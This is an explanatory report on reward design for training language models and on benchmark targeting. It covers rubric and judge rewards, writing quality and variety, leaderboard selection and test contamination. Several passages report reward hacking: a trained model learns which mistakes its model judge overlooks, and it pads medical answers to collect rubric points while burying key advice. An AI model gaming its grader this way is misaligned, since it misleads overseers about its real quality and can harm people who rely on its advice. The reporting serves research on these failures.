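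The choice between probability and log probability as the reward matters a great deal for long answers. Suppose a reference answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is 0.5^200, or about 6 × 10^−61. Better reasoning might raise each token's probability to 0.55, but the whole answer's probability would still be only about 10^−52. Both rewards are practically zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the difference. The natural logarithms are about −139 and −120, a difference large enough for the model to learn from.

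*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, February 2026) compared these rewards using two models with 3 billion parameters each. Both rewards worked on checkable mathematics. When Llama always chose the most probable next token, its success rate on the MATH benchmark rose from 17.1% to 42.7% with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, 44.2% with probability rewards and 43.3% with log-probability rewards. When it chose tokens partly by chance, its success rate was 34.7% with log-probability rewards, compared with 41.4% with right-or-wrong rewards.

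The team measured perplexity on proofs in ordinary language and on general requests. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns the reference answer a higher probability. On proofs, log-probability training reduced Llama's perplexity from 3.62 to 3.04, the same result as training it to imitate the reference answers, while probability rewards left it at 3.62. On general requests, probability rewards raised Llama's perplexity and slightly lowered Qwen's.

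Log-probability training matched imitation because it had more or less become imitation. Llama's reasoning on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, so the model went almost straight to the answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the untrained models already gave reference answers a higher probability after shorter reasoning, which may be why the reasoning began to shrink. Penalising short reasoning kept it long but hurt performance. The researchers have no complete explanation, but mention another team that eventually beat imitation on long answers with about ten times as much training.

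Perplexity also favours imitation, because imitation trains a model to make the reference answer probable. A good answer in different words would get no credit. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning did not help these small models predict the reference answers, but it does not show whether their own answers improved.

### Learning what the judge will accept

In Gunjal's experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so a model could have raised its score partly by learning which mistakes this judge overlooks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later Scale AI paper that Gunjal co-wrote, showed that this can happen. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge, then had three frontier models from different companies grade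 the same answers against the same rubrics.

At regular intervals, the team checked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, all three frontier models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end, so a growing share of the apparent progress was false. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the share of false credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

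In about 36% of the false credits, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example. In most of the others, the judge either assumed something the answer never stated or accepted a related point as the required one. Both judges made these kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. *Reward Engine* (2026) adds that model judges are sensitive to the position and presentation of answers.

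### What the criteria leave out

A more accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud's team compared answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

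The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including specific content. Criteria of this type made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about accuracy or what to leave out made up 8.6%. An expert can list the facts an answer should mention, but can't list every way it might mislead or bore the reader. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation rests on correlations, but it fits Gunjal's earlier finding that removing all the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%.

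*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal in medicine. After the team trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, which resemble the training rubrics. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the criteria that physicians had agreed on for many conversations, which the team had kept out of training. The trained model's answers were four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

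The length of the answers was more a symptom than the cause of the lower score, since cutting them by 42% didn't restore it. The team blames the way rubrics add up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy extras. To check this, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase caused. The team then grouped related criteria, so that an answer had to meet a whole group to earn its points, and added a condition that could void each group. Training on these rubrics raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. On HealthBench, training a model to imitate a set of good answers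 gave a score of 35.1, compared with 31.9 for ordinary rubric training.

Neither team had doctors compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Other models made the comparisons instead, and they don't always agree. In blind comparisons for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in 94%. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answers in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. In dialogue, both chose the trained model more often than not. The medical result is fairly convincing because grading by physicians' criteria supports the same conclusion, but the science result shows that a single model's verdict can be unreliable.

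### How much of the gap has closed

More precise criteria might solve some of these problems. Ball (2025) argues in *CAPE* that many judgements that seem subjective become objective once the context is clear. He had five people assess 500 model outputs. They agreed 63% of the time on whether an output was good medical advice, but 85% of the time on whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged reasons not to take them. Agreement reached 99% when they ran an explicit policy as a program, as expected, because they all ran the same program. Ball is the sole author and works at a company that promotes the method. His study also measures whether people agree that an answer meets a criterion, whereas the medical experiments failed because the criteria left out things that matter.

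Commercial systems appear to do much better than the small experimental models. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries and adjusts scores for length, which can influence automatic graders, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also collected answers from physicians in the relevant specialties, who had unlimited time and web access. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* (2026) listed scores of 43.7 for the physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 59 for the same model inside OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, and 62.7 for the leader, a system called MDIA.

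These scores don't prove that the models give better advice than physicians. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, and physicians may lose points because they write briefly. In another medical benchmark, *WHBench* (2026), experts' answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for a typical model. The results are also weak evidence about rubric training. OpenAI's clinical product beat the underlying model by about 11 points, and much of that gap may come from the instructions and tools added to the model.

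These methods have so far only partly closed the gap. Developers can now run reinforcement learning on almost any task for which someone can write criteria or a good answer, but these rewards are much less reliable than a verifier. Training on rubric rewards raised rubric scores and, in medicine, often made the answers worse by other measures. Log-probability rewards did no better than imitation outside checkable mathematics.

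Under the selection account, spending more on substitutes for an automatic check should help, and there is some support for this. In Mahmoud's experiments, the more expensive judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss fits the difficulty account, because even the more expensive judge could apply only the criteria that someone had thought to write down.

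## Prose and creative writing under reasoning-focused training

No automatic check can measure whether a short story is good, so if the selection account is right, models' prose should have gained little from the training that greatly improved their mathematics and code. Some users say it got worse. A common complaint is that GPT-5 "reads colder" than GPT-4o, the model it replaced in ChatGPT.

People mean at least four things by good writing. Suppose someone asks for a 200-word eulogy for a bus driver who retired in 1998. The eulogy is correct if it gets the facts right, and it follows instructions if it stays close to 200 words. Style is how well it reads. Variety is how much the eulogies differ, beyond the names, when a hundred people ask for one, so a single eulogy can't show it.

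Programs can partly check correctness and instruction-following, for example by counting words, and Tülu 3 used checks of this kind as training rewards. Judging style requires a reader. Variety is a property of a set of texts, so a reward that scores each answer by itself can't encourage it.

### Early signs of a trade-off

OpenAI published early evidence in September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* describes a test in which human trainers saw anonymised answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts and voted for the one they preferred. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* names "personal writing" as the category in which the trainers preferred GPT-4o. Writing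 evidently didn't see the same gains, but the vote can't show that reasoning training made it worse, because outsiders don't know how else the two models' training differed.

At a developer event in January 2026, Sam Altman was asked about complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was unwieldy. "I think we just screwed that up," he answered, according to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he blamed a decision to prioritize coding and reasoning, which he described as a resource trade-off rather than a lasting direction. He hoped later 5.x models would write much better than GPT-4.5.

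This remark supports the selection account unusually directly, since the head of the company attributes a weakness to the company's own choice. But it was spoken and concerned only one model, and neglect more easily explains why a skill fails to improve than why it declines. A blind comparison of the later models with GPT-4.5 would show whether OpenAI fixed the weakness, but the November 2026 comparison described below still used GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

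### Blind comparisons of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students of English or psychology judge 60 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which story. The models wrote the stories from 20 premises, most of them from a Reddit writing forum.

| Match-up | Votes for the reasoning model |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% |
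| GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning longer, against GPT-4o | 62.9% |

None of these results differs significantly from an even split. The DeepSeek comparison is the most informative, because V3 and R1 share a base model and differ mainly in R1's reasoning training. Reinforcement learning on that base greatly improved R1-Zero's mathematics, but R1's stories showed no comparable improvement over V3's. Readers chose R1's stories as more emotionally provoking in 61.4% of votes, but leaned towards V3's as more engaging.

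The readers hardly agreed. One chose the reasoning models' stories 80% of the time and another 36.7%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Readers also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences, which may account for part of GPT-5's lead. The results fit a stall in writing quality better than a decline.

*R2-Write* (2026) suggests why reasoning skill carries over so poorly to writing. It used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to classify the steps in the reasoning of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. On mathematics, the models often checked an answer or went back to try another route, which helped, but they rarely did either on writing tasks. Models that have learned to revise their work in mathematics apparently don't do so in writing unless they are trained to, which *R2-Write* set out to do. If so, more reasoning of the same kind wouldn't help much, which is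 consistent with GPT-5's votes rising by only 2.9 points when it reasoned about one and a half times as long.

### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested the variety of 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. The researchers collected 50 answers per request from each model and used text embeddings to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Different models' answers were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and less often to a weaver.

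In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request look alike even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Among pairs of same-prompt answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the 0.8 mark. Jiang's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. The topic of time was also a favourable example, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer's team tested.

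Even so, in their own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers about time mentioned a river. It is unclear whether that is a failing of models, because nobody asked people for metaphors under the same conditions, and many might also have said "river".

### Which stage of training narrows the range

Jiang's team compared finished models, which says little about where in training the sameness arises. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to the people who rate answers for preference training. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang's team took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that raters tended to call the more predictable answer more helpful. Predictable here means more probable according to a base model. The team describes the resulting reward as

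reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

where α is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar. Preference training balances this reward against a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the base model. The best result for the training procedure is then

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 4, and after training the model produces the first joke 87% of the time, the second 11% and the third 2%. This happens because training amplifies the raters' slight preference for familiar text, even though they don't think the first joke is better. The example shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because Zhang's estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, use the average log probability per token, while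 the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer.

The same paper contains evidence that preference training is only part of the cause. When continuing poems, the 70-billion-parameter base model behind Tülu 3 had a diversity score of 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after imitation training and to 10.8% after preference training, so more than half of the diversity was lost before preference training began. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) likewise found that Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 gave strikingly similar outputs after imitation training alone. However, which stage reduces variety more depends on the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many continuations OLMo 2 treats as plausible while writing a story. Imitation training reduced that number more at 7 billion parameters, while preference training reduced it more at 13 billion.

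Seeing what RLVR does by itself requires a model that skipped the other post-training stages. The Allen Institute published such models alongside Olmo 3, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares them with models that went through the usual stages. Each model wrote 16 stories per prompt. The table gives the effective number of distinct stories, from 1 if all 16 were the same to 16 if they had nothing in common, and each model's win rate against the base model's stories, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

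| Version of Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) | Distinct stories out of 16 | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.9 | – |
| Think: imitation of reasoning models, preference training, RLVR | about 2.6 | over 97% |
| Instruct: broader imitation, preference training, RLVR | about 2.6 | over 97% |
| RL-Zero: reinforcement learning only | about the same as the base model | about 50% |

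The stories became better and less varied in the versions that had also gone through imitation and preference training, but reinforcement learning alone had neither effect. Across all 15 tasks in the study, imitation removed 62% of the base model's variety in the Think version, preference training removed another 4%, and RLVR restored 4%. In the Instruct version, imitation removed 38%, preference training 23% and RLVR 5%.

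RLVR can sometimes reduce variety too. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured a further drop in variety after RLVR in OLMo 2. Reasoning-focused training can also have this effect if the term includes imitation, because the Think version lost most of its variety while learning to imitate solutions from two reasoning models. But formulaic stories probably come from a stage of training other than RLVR. The loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that imitation training can correct both too little variety and too much.

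The sameness is mostly in the content. In the Think version's stories, the variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. For example, when Zhang's team asked a model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", a woman named Elara vanished and left her side of the bed cold in all three samples.

Changing the prompt restores some of the lost variety. When Zhang's team asked for five stories with their probabilities, the model wrote about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed mid-song. On a scale from 1 to 4, people's ratings of the variety of such answers rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. The probabilities may matter less than the number of answers, since a plain request for several jokes scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also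 found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for many answers at once.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made at the time of use cannot restore the lost variety on their own, but the remedy they examined most closely was switching off the model's reasoning, which made little difference. Zhang's results suggest that much of the variety is still in the model and that training has changed what it produces by default.

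### Writers against prompted and fine-tuned models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested directly whether a model could write better prose if trained to. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writers received 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of the intended content, and they had no time limit.

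GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For a second condition, the team bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each passage. The team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's text. The team excluded the test passages from this training.

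The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often they all chose the AI passage, with the published odds ratio in brackets.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Models trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers: which is better written? | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
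| Expert writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

Each odds ratio is the AI passage's odds of being chosen divided by the human passage's odds. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is (p / (1 − p))², so a ratio of 8.16 means they chose it about three times in four. The percentages for the prompted models were calculated with this formula.

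Training on the author's books reversed the experts' verdict. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, and clichés no longer helped to explain which passages experts rejected. The fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and results were no better for authors with more published text. The median cost was $81 per author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed the expert judges afterwards and found that learning they had preferred AI text had made the judges less confident in their own taste.

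This result counts against the view that literary prose is hard for current learning methods. A small amount of training by imitation removed a weakness that trained readers had seen clearly, even though the task had no verifier and the underlying model was an ordinary GPT-4o. The clichés in the prompted passages came at least partly from how developers had trained the model, rather than from a limit on what it could learn.

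The experiment supports that conclusion for short passages that imitate an author's style. The instructions supplied the characters and events, so the models didn't have to invent a plot, and at 450 words they didn't have to keep a long story coherent. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that models of the time couldn't balance plot, theme and quality over thousands of words. A defender of the difficulty account can accept that models can learn an author's style from their books and still hold that originality is hard, because by definition there are no examples of it to imitate.

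The human writers were also at a disadvantage, because they were imitating another author from 20 excerpts, while each fine-tuned model had trained on everything that author had published. The result might have been different if they had written in their own voices. The two AI conditions also differed in more than the training, since the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors. Finally, the judges saw only one passage from each of the 30 fine-tuned models, so the design could not reveal whether a model that wrote one excellent passage would repeat its devices in every later one.

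General readers had liked the prompted passages from the start, and a much larger but less controlled test had a similar result. In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that an AI model chose the human passages and then wrote its own version of each. Not all the human passages were especially good, in the blogger's opinion, and at least one was famous enough to recognise. Rewriting a finished passage is also much easier than starting from nothing.

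### Rewarding good writing directly

Fine-tuning a model on one author's books teaches it to imitate that author. To improve a general assistant's prose by reinforcement learning, a developer needs a reward for good writing, and several teams have tried to build one. *LitBench* (2025) compared stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and took readers' upvotes as a sign of which was better. *Writing-Zero* (2025) picked one of the model's own drafts as a reference and had a grading model judge whether each other draft was better or worse, instead of giving absolute scores. This suits writing because people find it easier to say which of two stories they prefer than to score either out of ten. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a reward model for stories that explains its judgement in words, which is meant to give the writer model more guidance than a number alone.

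All such rewards depend on whose taste they copy. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that the preferences of non-experts can't certify expert quality. In Chakrabarty's table, general readers preferred the AI's writing 57% of the time and experts 27%, judging the same prompted passages. A reward model trained on the general readers' votes would have scored GPT-4o's clichés above the work of trained writers. Choosing the raters is therefore another way developers decide what their models will be good at.

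*Aligning Autoresearch* instead tries to learn a reward that recognises expert writing. When the writer model was set against this reward model, the reward model eventually could not distinguish the human text from the machine's. This could mean that the machine's text had become as good as the experts', or that the reward model was not capable enough to detect the remaining difference, and the score is the same in both cases.

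Experts don't fully agree either, so choosing the right raters doesn't completely solve the problem. Jiang's team had 25 people judge each answer in part of their data, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed. Averaging those tastes favours text that nobody objects to. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that deliberately reward difference, such as DivPO, which selects good answers that are also rare, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness.

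*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) uses no reward. Its method starts from a finished text and works backwards to a plan of reasoning that could have led to it, which a model can then learn from. Like Chakrabarty's fine-tuning, this requires good writing, which is plentiful.

### Scores from model judges

Developers mostly use another model to judge whether any of this works, since human readers are slow and expensive. The November 2026 story comparison tested this practice with a new judge built from Llama and Qwen models, which rated each story from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and engagement. The judge was tuned on older stories that people had already rated. Its ratings had a 0.644 correlation with the human averages, higher than that of an earlier judge built on GPT-4o.

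On the new stories, the judge preferred the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while people gave it 55.2% of their votes. In the DeepSeek pairs, the judge favoured R1 95% of the time and readers 42.9%. The judge models came from different families than the contestants, so they weren't simply favouring their own prose. Part of the bias was related to sentence length. The older stories had also differed more in quality, and a judge that can tell a weak story from a good one may be of little use in choosing between two good ones.

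Several reassuring findings about prose depend on judges of this kind. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) concludes that its method for better reasoning leaves creative writing largely intact, based on Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the Creative Writing v3 benchmark. Zhang's team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show that more varied poems were no worse. The trained Olmo models' 97% win rate also comes from a model judge, but they were compared with a raw base model, and a gap that wide is probably real. Leading models on a writing leaderboard are much closer together, and this judge's verdicts on stories that close were nearly unanimous even though readers disagreed.

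## How benchmarks become training targets

Unlike stories, mathematics and code have agreed scores, which gives developers a reason to train for the scores themselves, as Karpathy believed they do. If he was right, some of a model's apparent strengths may be limited to particular tests, whereas the selection account concerns skill.

Benchmark targeting means choosing data, training or model versions so as to raise the score on a particular benchmark. It ranges from ordinary teaching to what a school would call cheating:

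| Practice | Example | Benchmark score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the tested skill broadly | Many kinds of mathematics problem from many sources | Rises | Rises about as much |
| Practising the format | Multiple-choice questions from other tests | Rises, often sharply | Changes little, apart from the ability to answer in that format |
| Generating test-like data | New word problems in the style of a benchmark | Rises | Rises less than the score |
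| Publishing the best of many versions | Testing 27 versions and releasing the top scorer | Rises, partly by luck | Stays the same if the versions are equally good |
| Training on the answers | Test questions and solutions in the training data | Rises | Changes little |

To tell whether a model has learned a skill or only how to score well on a benchmark, a researcher needs a held-out test of the same skill that could not have been used in training or model selection. A model that has learned the skill should do about as well on the held-out test as on the benchmark.

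### Practising the format

Some developers have openly described targeting benchmarks in their technical reports. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found such descriptions in reports from late 2023 onwards. The Qwen and Olmo 1.7 developers included instructions with example answers in pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question-answering, and the Gemma and Llama 3 developers chose their pretraining data mixtures by testing candidates on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call these practices "training on the test task" and don't regard them as malpractice.

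To measure its effect, they compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Newer models might score higher simply because their developers spent more computing power, so the team fitted the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

where C is the amount of computation in pretraining, c is the point on the logarithmic scale below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems.

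The team then trained every model further on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant. Scores still rose with computation, so the models hadn't reached a ceiling. If newer models had learned more from each unit of computation, they should have stayed ahead.

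A further experiment tested the effect of question format. Newer models had no significant lead on two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. These tests usually score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. When the team listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models took a large lead on the same questions. Neither wider knowledge nor memorised answers can easily explain a lead that depends on the question's format.

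The extra practice is harder to interpret for mathematics, because hundreds of thousands of worked problems teach a model both to solve word problems and to present the answer. Some of the 19-point lead may therefore have been a real skill that earlier developers hadn't trained. In that case targeting produced the strength, as the selection account predicts. The MMLU lead looks more like skill at taking multiple-choice tests.

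### Generating data that resembles the test

A developer can have a model write thousands of problems in the style of a benchmark without copying any of them. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, call this "benchmaxxing". They compared it with training on the test set itself, using models of several sizes, and measured the effect with an Inflation Score:

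inflation = gap with the added data − gap without it

The gap is the model's accuracy on the benchmark minus its accuracy on a held-out set that tests the same capability.

Suppose a model scores 40% on the benchmark and 38% on the held-out set. With the added data, it scores 60% and 45%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 15, so the inflation is 13 points. If the held-out score had risen to 58%, the inflation would be zero. Subtracting the original gap allows for held-out questions that are slightly harder. Even in the inflated case, the model gained 7 points on questions the added data wasn't modeled on, so a high Inflation Score doesn't mean that the model learned nothing.

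Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic data that resembles a test can inflate a score as much as training on the test itself. They also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. A question about a baker's remaining biscuits might become one about parts left on an assembly line, with the same sums in the same order. Models trained on test-like data did substantially worse on the rewritten problems, which suggests they had learned shortcuts tied to the benchmark's usual wording.

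The usual safeguards are weak against this. Developers "decontaminate" their data by searching it for copies of test questions, but *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (2024) had already warned that rephrased questions would get past a search for matching words. Some teams now look for similar meanings too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared the full text of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. But a new problem in the style of a benchmark isn't a copy in any of these senses. Thankaraj's team had better but still imperfect results with gradient similarity, which measures whether a training example and a test question would change the model's internal numbers in the same direction.

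*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The researchers split a synthetic dataset by how closely each sample resembled any GSM8K question, then trained separate models on the two parts. Closeness to the benchmark did not explain the gains on GSM8K. However, they measured closeness with text embeddings, a kind of measure that Thankaraj's team found less reliable, so the "distant" samples may still have exercised the same habits.

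Thankaraj's team also audited 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found patterns similar to those in the experiments. The audit's evidence that developers deliberately targeted benchmarks is weaker than the experiments' evidence of what such targeting does. A developer who only wants a model to be good at school mathematics will also generate many short word problems, and an outsider may not be able to tell the difference.

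### Choosing the best of many private versions

A company can raise a published score without further training by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The main dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses the votes to estimate a strength π for each model, such that model i beats model j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j), and then converts these strengths into scores. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64%.

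*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Including the site's vision leaderboard brings Meta's total to 43. Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

An invented example shows why the practice raises scores. Suppose a company has 27 equally good versions, each with a true score of 1,300. Each measured score comes from a sample of votes, so it has a random error, with a standard deviation of, say, 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version will score about 1,320. The company gains about 20 points by publishing that version, although the version is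 no better than the other 26.

If the versions' true scores differ, part of the gain is real. If those scores also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured score will be about 28 points above average, with 14 points due to luck and 14 due to voters preferring that version.

Cohere tried this on the live site by submitting the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

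LMArena, the company that runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits ordinary noise when it picks the best of many versions. More persuasively, LMArena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new users vote on the released model. It also objected that Singh's team had chosen the amount of noise in their simulation arbitrarily. Their paper does give inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

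Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the number of votes. LMArena's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which would make the best of 27 equal versions score about 10 points too high. The margins of error in Cohere's test, roughly 21 points either way, imply a standard deviation of about 11 points and a boost of about 22. Votes cast after a version is chosen reduce this boost. If a version was chosen on 3,000 votes and then receives 9,000 more, a boost of 20 points falls to 5. But companies announce their rankings at launch, when there are few new votes.

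Willison argued that LMArena encourages companies to game its rankings if they can test dozens of models and leave the lower scores unpublished. He was disappointed that LMArena's first response on social media didn't address this incentive. LMArena kept private testing, which it says is open to every developer, but under its September 2025 policy it marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive.

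Private testing also gives a company users' prompts, which it can train on. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the data coming from the arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against a Llama model. Their scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). Singh's team suspected overfitting. LMArena objected that another model, not human voters, had judged the Arena-Hard answers. A further problem is that MMLU doesn't test conversation, and a model could become much better at helping people without learning more facts. A fairer check would have used conversations from a different group of users.

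### Training on the answers

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, has the most direct effect on a score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested this by pretraining small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. Scores rose with the number of copies and model size. Models this small would normally do very badly on such problems, so the high scores came from memorizing the test.

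Nobody usually knows how many copies of a benchmark are in a commercial model's training data. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, measured the effect of this exposure by writing new, held-out questions similar to those in the section of TruthfulQA on common misconceptions. To show that the new questions weren't simply harder, they tested three models from before TruthfulQA's release, which did about equally well on both sets. People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, no better than chance, and neither a trained classifier nor a comparison of meanings could separate the sets.

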